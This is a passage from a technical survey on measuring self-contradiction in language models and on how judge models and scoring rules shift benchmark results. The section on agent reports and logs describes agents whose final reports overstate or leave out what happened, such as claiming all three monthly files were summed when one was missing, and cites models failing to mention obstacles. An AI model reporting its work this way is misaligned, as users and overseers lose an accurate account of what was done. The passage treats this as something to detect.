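The list keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but the last step creates a gap. Suppose an assistant says a hotel has a pool, and the reference document doesn't mention one. The checker labels the claim as lacking evidence and discards it. If the assistant later says the hotel has no pool, the checker misses the contradiction because the first claim isn't on the list.

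Lewis and colleagues tested the checker on 500 dialogues from RGM-Contradictions, a dataset in which a speaker's reply may contradict something they said earlier. Half the dialogues contained a contradiction. In one example, a speaker's brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another. Both claims could be true if the speaker had two brothers, but the dialogue makes clear that there is only one.

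The standard checker verifies and sorts claims without using the conversation itself, so the researchers tried adding the conversation, both with and without the list of earlier claims. They also tested a plain judge that doesn't split the reply into claims. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model used as checker | Standard | With conversation | With conversation, without earlier claims | Plain judge |
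|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 1.6 without the conversation, because it found only two of the 250 contradictions. Adding the conversation raised its score by 41 points. GPT-5 gained the most, 61 points. The list of earlier claims made almost no difference to GPT-5 once it had the conversation, but the list helped the weaker models considerably.

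The F1 scores can mislead because half the dialogues contained a contradiction, so a judge that flagged every dialogue would score 66.7. Llama's F1 of 67.0 as a plain judge is therefore not evidence that it can detect contradictions. It flagged about 455 of the 500 dialogues and classified only 53.4% correctly. DeepSeek's F1 as a plain judge was below 66.7, but it classified 72% of the dialogues correctly.

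Even GPT-5 would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. As a plain judge, it found 86.8% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent dialogues. If 2% of dialogues contained a contradiction, about 18% of those it flagged would actually contain one.

Contradictions seem to be rare in the kind of dialogue that Lewis and colleagues mainly studied. Their annotators labeled 888 claims from 140 conversations and marked only eight as contradicted, a label that also covers conflicts with the reference document. The researchers had included 20 of the conversations because the checker, running on DeepSeek, had predicted a contradiction. The eight claims came from at most eight conversations, so the annotators did not confirm at least 12 of those predictions.

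DiaHalu, a 2024 benchmark of dialogues that experts labeled for hallucinations, groups conflicts with the user's input, the context and the speaker's own words into one category called incoherence. A detector's score on this category therefore doesn't show how well it finds self-contradictions.

### Contradictions in long stories

Judging contradictions takes more care in fiction. A character who claims to be an only child and later visits a sister may be lying. If the narrator makes both claims, or nothing in the story explains the conflict, the author has probably made a mistake. A judge therefore needs to check who makes each statement, when it applies and whether the story later explains the conflict.

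*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tests whether models can spot plot holes, which the researchers created by planting contradictions in human-written stories. Models struggled with the task and did worse on longer stories. The researchers also checked text written by models, and detected plot holes over 50% more often in summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in generated stories. Automatic detection is unreliable, so some of that increase may be false alarms.

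Length makes the search harder. A story with 600 claims has 179,700 pairs to compare, about 100 times as many as a text with 60. Two conflicting passages may also be many pages apart, with events in between that could explain the difference. A running list of facts about each character would reduce the number of comparisons, but it would have to record changes, because a character who lives in Oslo in chapter two can live in Bergen in chapter nine if she moves in chapter five.

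### Agent reports and logs

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by opening files or running programs. When it finishes, it usually writes a report for the user. The software that runs the agent can log every command and its result, so a tester can compare the report with what the agent did.

Suppose a user asks an agent for total first-quarter sales, which are stored in one file per month. According to the log, the agent opened the January and February files, the March file was missing, and sales for the two available months added up to $48,000.

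| Sentence in the report | Does it conflict with the log? | Does it disclose the missing file? |
|---|---|---|
| "I added up all three monthly files, for a total of $48,000." | Yes | No |
| "Total sales were $48,000." | Not explicitly | No |
| "Sales in January and February were $48,000." | No | No |
| "The March file was missing, so the $48,000 covers January and February only." | No | Yes |

The log makes the first sentence much easier to check than a claim in a biography. A claim about opening three files can only conflict with the log entries about opening files, so a tester doesn't have to compare every pair of statements. Those entries also give the file names, times and results, so the tester can tell whether the claim and the log describe the same event. A short program could check a claim like this one.

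The tester still has to account for the order of events. If a software test fails at step 40 and passes at step 60 after the agent fixes the code, the agent is correct to report that the test passes. A log also can't confirm every claim. It can show that an agent opened a contract, but not that it "reviewed the contract carefully".

A report that conflicts with a log is a self-contradiction in the strict sense only if the model wrote the conflicting part of the log. The software wrote the message about the missing file. If the model received that message and then reported using all three files, its report conflicts with text in its prompt, which is context inconsistency. If the model had also noted during the task that the March file was missing, the report would contradict the model's own words too. For most purposes, a tester can count both kinds of conflict, as long as the results list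 them separately.

The second sentence in the table, "Total sales were $48,000", is harder to classify. The user asked about the quarter, so they will probably take the figure as the quarterly total and be misled. But the sentence names no period, and a judge that looks for two explicitly incompatible statements may pass it. The tester should decide in advance whether to read a report as an answer to the user's request. If so, the sentence claims that sales for the quarter were $48,000, which the agent had no basis for saying.

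An agent can leave out an obstacle without contradicting itself. The third sentence is true and agrees with the log, but it doesn't explain why March is absent. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the problem.

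A search for contradictions would miss many of these cases, because if the report never mentions the file, the judge has no statement to compare with the log. To catch them, the tester has to list the obstacles in the log that affected the result and check whether the report mentions each one. The tester can then separately check the report's claims for conflicts with the log.

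## How judges and scoring rules change the result

A judge decides whether each response passes, and a scoring rule turns those decisions into a number. Changing either can move a model's score by more than the gap between the models being compared, even if the responses stay the same.

### Giving the judge an easier question

A tester might give a judge model the e-reader conversation from MultiChallenge and ask whether the last reply is consistent with the earlier ones. To answer correctly, the judge has to detect the skipped registration step. Most of the tested models missed that step, and the judge is often one of those models or a similar one.

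Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one, in which, for each item, a person writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final response alone. For the e-reader, the question could be "Does the response tell the user to register the device?" The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed with human raters.

| Category | Judge reads the whole conversation | Judge answers one prepared question |
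|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44% | 92% |
| Inference memory | 38% | 95% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 32% | 95% |
| Self-coherence | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

The human raters passed only about a quarter of the self-coherence responses, so a judge that marked every response as a fail would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. The actual judge agreed only 31% of the time, so it must have passed at least 58% of the responses that people rejected. A judge that overlooks the same detail as the tested model would make this kind of error.

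Research on single questions has found similar results. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that judges grading mathematics often repeated the mistakes in the answers they were grading. It suggests having the judge first write its own answer as a reference, which helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately when given a correct reference answer.

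Because they relied on prepared questions, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had to leave out items whose question was too hard for current judges, which may make the benchmark easier. They keep those items private until judges can handle them.

A prepared question also detects only the failure its author expected. If a response tells the user to register the e-reader but contradicts earlier advice about charging it, the judge will pass it, because the judge never sees that advice. The author also has to record which answer means a pass. According to the paper, "yes" means a pass, but one of its example questions is whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts, where "yes" would mean a failure.

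### One benchmark, two judges

The choice of judge affects scores even when the questions are the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives MultiChallenge scores from two judges: GPT-4o, the default at the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model.

| Model tested | Score with GPT-4o as judge | Score with o3-mini as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% | 6.3 |
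| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% | 16.1 |

In its announcement, OpenAI highlights GPT-4.1's lead of 10.5 points over GPT-4o, which was scored with GPT-4o as the judge and falls to 6.3 points with o3-mini. GPT-4.1 nano is about five points behind GPT-4o mini with one judge and about five points ahead with the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores" responses and that o3-mini was more accurate on the samples it inspected.

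These results are hard to reconcile with 94% agreement. A judge that agrees with people on 94% of responses can't have a pass rate more than six points away from theirs. The two judges differ by 16 points on GPT-4.1 nano, so if they scored the same responses, at least one was eight or more points away from people's pass rate. The 94% figure comes from responses by six models from 2024 and may not hold for later models.

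Scale AI replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in early 2026. Gupta and Siegel report that agreement with people rose by more than five points but don't give the new level. A rise of that size from 94% would mean almost perfect agreement, so the old judge's agreement was probably already below 94% by then. Scale AI also revised the prepared questions for some items, which may account for part of the improvement.

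### Agreement between judges

Ye and colleagues used three judges from different companies for Hy-MultiTurn: GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge received the conversation, the response and one criterion at a time, and decided whether the response met it. A program scored the tasks on edits.

Over 77,481 decisions, pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two judges that both pass most responses will often agree even if they pay no attention to the text. Kappa adjusts for this:

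kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Ye and colleagues report a kappa of 0.835, using Fleiss' version for three or more judges. That implies a chance agreement of about 64%, so the judges' actual agreement was about 94%, or 30 of the 36 percentage points possible above chance.

Kappa is especially useful for rare failures such as contradictions. Suppose two judges each flag 2% of responses as contradictory but never flag the same one. They agree on 96% of the responses because both pass nearly everything. The agreement expected by chance is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

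Qwen 3.6 was the most lenient of the three judges. Averaged over the 22 model configurations, it gave a weighted credit of 63.8%, compared with 60.1% from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 59.0% from GPT-5.2. Ye and colleagues describe Qwen as 3 to 4 points more lenient than the other two, but the differences between these averages are 3.7 and 4.8 points. They found no significant sign that judges favored models from their own family.

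The judges ranked the configurations almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 for every pair of judges. But the 22 configurations' scores ranged from about 40% to 80%, and with a spread that wide, the correlation can be high even if judges order closely scored configurations differently. Claude Opus 4.6 came seventh with 67.7% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but tied for third with 76.4% when Qwen 3.6 was. The judges also disagreed more on some types of failure than on others. On tasks about acting too early, their averages differed by almost ten points, while the best and worst configurations were only 15 points apart.

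Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when all three accept a list that includes a plant toxic to cats. Ye and colleagues had people check some failures while selecting the tasks, but they don't report the judges' accuracy against human labels. A judge that gives the same verdict every time can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

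A judge can also agree with people on most answers and still have a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. Most of the disagreements went in one direction. The judge rejected 10.8% of all the answers when people had accepted them, and the reverse happened for only 0.9%. As a result, the judge reported a failure rate of 37.9%, compared with 28.0% from the human raters, partly because it rejected correct answers that lacked detail.

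### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the failure rate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. The rate it reports combines real failures with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

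Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of responses as contradictory, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

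(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Out of 1,000 responses, about 93 would contain a contradiction, and the judge would catch 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 907 responses without one, for a total of 120 flagged.

This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 20%. Below that, it overstates the rate. Above that, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so a true rate of 50% would appear as 42.5%. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of ten points appears as 7.5. If it flags fewer than 5% of responses, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone could explain every flag.

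The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample of responses that people have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. In terms of failures, with n judged responses and a labeled sample of F failures and S sound responses,

variance = [observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ S + (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ F] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

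The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The example uses 1,000 judged responses and a labeled sample of 100 failures and 100 sound responses. This gives a margin of about 5.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 15%.

More than three quarters of that variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of the responses are sound and each false alarm adds to the observed rate. Labeling 160 sound responses and 40 failures instead, still 200 in total, would cut the margin to about 5.1 points. Lee and colleagues recommend first labeling a small pilot sample, such as ten of each kind, and then using the estimated error rates to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds.

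The correction works badly when the judge is weak, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a judge that does little better than guessing. The judge that Goldstein and colleagues used for LIFT-Bench flagged 33 of the 78 responses that annotators had rejected, a sensitivity of 42%. Even with a specificity of 95%, the divisor would be 0.37, and a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate would become an error of 2.7 points.

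Comparing two models is riskier still. Lee and colleagues show that testers can reuse a judge's error rates on new responses with a different share of failures, provided the error rates stay the same. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can differ considerably between models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

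Suppose two models both contradict themselves in 10% of responses, but the second writes in a more complicated style, so the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. With a sensitivity of 0.80 for both, the judge flags 12.5% of the first model's responses and 17% of the second's. If the tester corrects both figures with the first model's error rates, they become 10% and 16%, which widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 6. Testers should therefore have people label a sample of responses from every model they want to rank.

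### Average credit, strict accuracy and gates

Scoring rules can disagree even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a user asks for a week's menu of school lunches for a child with a peanut allergy. The request contains ten equally weighted requirements, including avoiding peanuts and staying under 200 words.

| Response | Average credit | Strict accuracy | Average credit with a gate on peanuts |
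|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten requirements | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| Runs to 210 words but meets the other nine | 90% | Fail | 90% |
| Includes peanut noodles but meets the other nine | 90% | Fail | 0% |

Average credit and strict accuracy both treat the peanut noodles and the ten extra words as equally serious, but the gate does not. The Constraint Score gives some requirements more weight than others, but it would still give partial credit for the noodles.

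The gap between average credit and strict accuracy depends on how often a model's failures occur in the same response. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all ten in about 60% of its responses (0.95¹⁰). Strict accuracy would be 95% if the failures always occurred together, and 50% if no two ever occurred in the same response. Testers therefore can't calculate strict accuracy from the average and have to report both.

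Weighted credit and strict accuracy can rank models differently. On Hy-MultiTurn, Tencent's Hy3 with reasoning scored higher than Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro on weighted credit (67.2% versus 62.9%) but slightly lower on strict accuracy (24.4% versus 25.5%). Ye and colleagues found that Hy3 often captured the main point of a task but left out details. In one content moderation task, it covered several of the required policies but omitted the rules on fraud templates.

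Testers use weighted credit to rank models and strict accuracy to judge whether a user could use the response as it stands. They apply gates, which fail the whole response for a single error, only where that error makes the rest worthless. In a table with dozens of prices, a gate would treat one wrong figure the same as 20, so the score wouldn't show how close the model came.

Strict accuracy and gates both increase the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the requirements that a response meets, a flawless response loses little average credit. Under strict accuracy, if the judge's mistakes are independent, it would fail about 10% of the time with ten requirements and 45% with 60. Hy-MultiTurn's tasks on picking the right object have up to 176 criteria, so even rare judging errors could lower strict accuracy considerably. A tester who uses strict accuracy should have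 people recheck responses that failed only one or two requirements.

The name of a score can also mislead. In PRISM, Wu and colleagues convert every result to a score out of 100 and define

hallucination rate = 100 − score

For open-ended tasks, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 5, and the hallucination rate is the share of points lost. An answer that scores 4 counts as 20% hallucination, even if it lost the point for vague wording and contains nothing false or contrary to the instructions. A model that scores 4 on all of 100 answers has the same rate as one that scores 5 on 80 answers and 0 on the other 20. "Lost-score rate" would be a more accurate name for this measure.

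Ratings on a scale can vary from one attempt to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate each response ten times without a reference answer. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. A yes-or-no question about one requirement is usually easier to answer consistently, and a person can check the verdict.

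### Refusals and requests for clarification

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, fails 20 and refuses to answer the other 20. Its failure rate is 20% if refusals count as passes, 25% if the tester leaves them out, and 40% if they count as failures. A published rate means little unless the tester states which rule they used.

Whether a refusal or a question should pass depends on the item. If the request is complete and harmless, a refusal or an unnecessary question should count as a failure to follow the instruction, because the user doesn't get what they asked for. If essential information is missing, a response that points this out should pass. The tester should therefore decide for each item, before running any models, whether a good response would answer, ask or decline. If the model asks a reasonable question, the tester can supply a prepared answer and judge the next response as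 well.

In a test for self-contradiction, a refusal usually contains no claim to compare, so the tester should leave it out of the contradiction rate and count it separately.

Sometimes declining is only part of the correct response. In Hy-MultiTurn's task about quarantining medicine, the model should record what it knows and which conditions are still unmet, without writing the table of quarantine actions. A response that only refuses fails, and so does one that says "no quarantine for now" but lists the actions in a notes column.

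Judge models may score requests for clarification unfairly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that judges tend to favor answers that are longer, better formatted and free of expressions of uncertainty. A good request for clarification is often short, plain and openly uncertain. When people label responses to measure a judge's error rates, the sample should include both useful and unnecessary requests for clarification.

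Technical failures should be labelled separately. Ye and colleagues excluded empty responses and those that reached the length limit, which removed at most two of the 209 tasks for any model. Excluding so few hardly affects the results, but if a model often reached the length limit, excluding those responses would hide a problem that its users would notice.

### How many items a score needs

A score also depends on which items the test happens to include. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the approximate 95% margin of error is

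margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 20 of MultiChallenge's 44 self-coherence items, or 45%. The formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.4545 × 0.5455 ÷ 44), which is the 15 points or so mentioned earlier. The model's pass rate on similar items could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. A margin of five points would take about 380 items.

The paper doesn't explain why the published benchmark has 50 self-coherence items instead of 44. Its results for the six original models fit category sizes of 118, 70, 41 and 44, while its list of items gives 113, 69, 41 and 50. Both sets add up to 273. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues most likely moved six items into the self-coherence category after testing those models.

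When models answer the same items, the tester should compare them item by item. Claude passed 20 self-coherence items and o1-preview passed 15. In the best case for Claude, it passed the same 15 items and five more. If the two models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16), so even this case would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

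Published margins of error don't always include the uncertainty from the choice of test conversations. In April 2026, the online ranking for the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 60.61%, plus or minus 0.38 points. Sampling error from the benchmark's 273 conversations would alone give a margin of almost six points. The published margin probably reflects how much the score varies when the model repeats the same test, not how much it would change with a different set of conversations.

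A large number of verdicts can also make a result look more precise than it is. Hy-MultiTurn's 77,481 verdicts come from only 174 tasks, and verdicts on the same task are related because a model that misunderstands one conversation may miss dozens of criteria at once. Testers should calculate the margin of error from the variation between tasks, not between individual criteria.

Adding items reduces sampling error but not bias in the judge. With a million responses, the measured contradiction rate in the earlier example would still be 12% when the true rate was 9.3%.

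## Building test items whose correct verdict is known in advance

When testers know an item's correct verdict in advance, they can measure a judge model's errors, and sometimes they don't need one. There are four main ways to build such items.

| Method | What the tester knows in advance | What the results don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a flaw in a transcript | Where the flaw is and what type it is | How often models produce that flaw themselves |
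| Ask about a secret the model claims to have chosen | Which answers are still possible at each point | Whether a consistent model really chose anything |
| Fix the answer, then add distractions | What a correct final response contains | How common the failure is in ordinary use |
| Search for prompts that make models fail | That several models have already failed the item | How those models compare with models outside the search |

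### Planting a flaw

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. The assistant makes a single mistake, in one turn of only one of the two conversations. The judge has to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. Two of the seven types are self-contradiction and forgetting an instruction.

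GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations. For a contradiction, it had to include a correct claim early on and later change that claim using different words, so that the wording alone would not reveal the conflict. For a forgotten instruction, the user sets a rule about content, and the assistant follows it for several turns and then quietly breaks it. Tang and colleagues excluded rules about format because it is easy to spot when they are broken.

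The benchmark's example of a contradiction changes "primary factor" to "one of several factors". By the stricter definition used here, this isn't a contradiction, because a primary factor can be one of several. A judge that passed this item would be right, but the benchmark would mark the judge wrong. A safer planted contradiction would change "the main cause of the delay" to "a smaller cause than the weather", because those two claims can't both be true.

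GPT-5.5 wrote the clean and flawed conversations separately. If the clean one were a corrected copy of the flawed one, a judge could find the only difference between them without understanding it. GPT-5.5 also gave the assistants in both conversations the same opportunity to fail. If the flaw is a forgotten instruction, the user in the clean conversation also sets a rule, and the assistant follows it.

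GPT-5.5 was then given each pair and the intended location of its flaw. It checked that the outline made sense, that the planted flaw appeared in the right turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported every other factual claim. The table shows how many pairs passed for four of the seven types.

| Planted flaw | Pairs generated | Passed all three checks | Judges' results differed | Final set |
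|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 132 | 96 | 94 | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | 147 | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| Invented answer | 180 | 156 | 104 | 104 |
| Disorganized answer | 174 | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| All seven types | 1,200 | 821 | 703 | 652 |

The researchers dropped pairs on which all 21 judges got the same result, because those pairs can't separate good judges from bad ones. This removed a third of the invented answers but only two of the 96 planted contradictions.

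Some labels are still wrong. The researchers inspected 120 of the 703 pairs and found that 17 had problems such as a second flaw or an unclear type. They removed those 17 and the hardest 5% of the rest, where such problems were most common. At the same rate, about 83 of the 583 uninspected pairs would be faulty. Even if all 34 of the hardest pairs they removed were among those 83, about 49 faulty pairs would remain, or 7.5% of the final set.

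Tang and colleagues rated judges and pairs on the Elo scale used in chess:

probability that a judge is right = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and gpt-oss-20b the lowest, 762. The hardest type of flaw was failing to ask for clarification, with a median rating of 1525. On a pair with that rating, Gemini would be right about 92% of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 1%.

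Weak judges often labeled contradictions and other flaws as "evasion". Tang and colleagues suggest that these judges notice the flaw but can't name it. That explains at most part of their low scores, because the judges' ranking barely changed when the researchers stopped requiring them to name the right type of flaw (rank correlation 0.968). The weaker judges must also have been worse at finding the flawed conversation or turn.

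A judge also has an advantage on flaws it planted itself. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own pairs but seventh on a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges ranked in almost the same order on both sets. Testers should therefore use one model to plant flaws and different models as judges.

Choosing the worse of two conversations is also easier than the usual task of judging a single conversation that may have nothing wrong with it. When judges rated conversations one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the clean ones over four points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than one point.

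Planted flaws can be used to test detectors but not to estimate how often models contradict themselves, because the researchers asked for a flaw in every pair and drew its type at random. A judge's error rates on planted contradictions may also differ from its error rates on contradictions that models produce unprompted.

### Asking about a secret the model claims to have chosen

A tester can also get the model being tested to produce the contradiction. Suppose the model writes that it is thinking of a number from 1 to 10, and then that the number is odd and above 5. Only 7 and 9 are left. If it then writes that the number is neither 7 nor 9, it has contradicted itself. A program can track the remaining numbers, so the test needs no judge model.

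*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) does this with the game Bulls-and-Cows. One player chooses one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digits. After each guess, that player says how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. In November 2026, the researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice, which said each time that it had chosen a number. After each answer, a program worked out which numbers were still possible and guessed one of them at random.

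ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, between the fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its answers cut the possibilities to 6,864, then 810, 167, 20, 2 and finally 1, which the program then guessed: 73685. The only consistent reply was that all five digits were right, but ChatGPT answered that only two were. When asked for its number at the end, it gave 34785, which conflicted with five of its seven answers.

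Five games on one account are too few to estimate how often this happens, but each contradiction is certain if ChatGPT recognized the spoken guesses correctly. Even rare lapses add up over a game. In a simulation, a player that ignored its earlier answers on 5% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games.

A likely cause is that the model never stored a number. At each turn, a language model works from the text of the conversation and any private reasoning the system has saved. If the number appears in neither, the model has nothing to look up. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had thought of a word, but when the user paused the game and asked about it, the model replied that it had no specific word. Some newer systems keep private reasoning between turns, so testers should report whether the system they tested did.

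Consistent answers don't prove that the model chose a number, because it could make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, games against a player that did this took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest player. Naming a number at the end also proves little, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to show this. The tester repeats the game at temperature zero, so that every run is identical until the final question, and raises the temperature only for the reply. If the model names different numbers in different runs, it can't have chosen them earlier. Naming the same number every time doesn't prove that it chose one earlier, because it may just have a preference for that number.

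Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a missing choice by asking about every possible number. They started with a conversation in which the model says it has thought of a number from 1 to 10. In separate copies, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, with 200 runs for each. If the model really chooses one number per run and answers honestly, then

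P("yes" to 1) + P("yes" to 2) + … + P("yes" to 10) = 1

For seven of the 17 models, the sum was zero because they said no to every number. Each "no" could be true on its own, and only the total shows that something is wrong. A sum close to 1 doesn't prove that a model chose a number. For one version of GPT-4o, the sum was 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

The same researchers also tested the models with a guessing game about objects, using questions such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games of up to 250 questions, and GPT-4o did so in 173. The check for contradictions probably misses some, because the published rankings list each of the 60 objects under only one property, such as weight or length. It could catch answers that describe an object as heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat,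 but not answers that describe one as heavier than a train and smaller than a coffee bean.

A control run by Huang and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that most of these failures come from the model's inability to hold an object in mind. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. At least for GPT-4o, most of the contradictions seem to come from errors in comparing objects or following the questions. Any secret-choice test needs a control like this, in which the model is told the secret.

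Two other tests reduce the effect of gaps in knowledge by giving the model a list of possible secrets and their properties. The prompt in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tells the model to follow the list even where it defies common sense, for example by denying that a dog is a pet if the list doesn't label it as one. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a simulated user sometimes asks questions that earlier answers have settled. Only such questions can expose a contradiction, since any answer to an open question leaves at least one secret possible.

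### Fixing the answer before adding distractions

In a long conversation, an irrelevant message can accidentally change the correct answer. Ye and colleagues guarded against this in Hy-MultiTurn by building each task in a set order:

1. Choose one type of failure and a realistic setting.
2. Record the correct answer and everything it depends on. For a pricing task, this means every price and every revision. For the flower task, it means facts about toxic plants, with their sources.
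3. Write the messages that contain this information, and a final request that nobody could answer without them.
4. Write the scoring criteria from the record and the final request, then freeze the answer and the criteria.
5. Add between 5 and 40 or more irrelevant messages, and check that none of them changes the answer or gives it away.
6. Run the candidate tasks on several models and select the final set without seeing the models' names.

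In one task about livestreaming, the user mentions early on that they are in seventh grade, and the correct answer depends on their age. An added message implying that the user was an adult would change the correct answer, so the researchers would reject that message.

Freezing the criteria in step 4 also prevents testers from adjusting them after seeing how models respond. The short version from before step 5 can serve as a control. If a model passes the short version but fails the long one, the added messages probably caused the failure.

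For tasks scored by a program, the researchers also tested the program. They gave it responses that deserved full marks and altered copies with deliberate errors, and checked whether it rejected correct responses. One published task is to write a government notice that uses the Chinese word for "responsibility" exactly three times, each in a different paragraph. A tester could write a perfect notice, confirm that it gets full marks, then add the word a fourth time. The program should then mark only that requirement as failed, provided the extra word doesn't break another rule, such as the length limit. If the altered notice still gets full marks, the program isn't checking the requirement. If the perfect notice loses marks, the program will penalize models for correct work.

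Ye and colleagues kept 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks. They chose difficult tasks that separated strong models from weak ones, and removed tasks with ambiguous answers or unreliable scoring. Hiding the models' names prevents testers from deliberately targeting one model, but the selected tasks can still be unusually hard for the models used to select them.

The selection was also much stricter for some types of failure than for others. The researchers kept 35 of 700 candidates for distant references, but 35 of 50 for tracking the latest values. Models' lower scores on distant references may partly reflect this stricter selection.

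### Searching for failures

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues looked for hard conversations by having language models provoke failures. For each MultiChallenge item, a planner model devised a strategy, a second model played the user, and one of six leading models, chosen at random, played the assistant. The planner revised its strategy as the conversation went on and stopped when it detected a failure. If it found none within the turn limit, the researchers discarded the conversation. Human editors revised the rest, which took about 74 minutes per item, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch. The researchers kept an item only if at least three of the six models failed it.

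Keeping only the items that at least three of six models fail is an efficient way to find hard items, but it understates those models' scores. Suppose each model passes 80% of a large pool of equally hard items, and their failures are independent. At least three models will fail on about 10% of the items. The six models pass an average of 47% on those items, because the tester kept the ones on which they happened to do badly. A seventh model of the same ability would still pass 80% of them. In practice, some items are harder for every model, so the seventh model's score would fall too, but by less.

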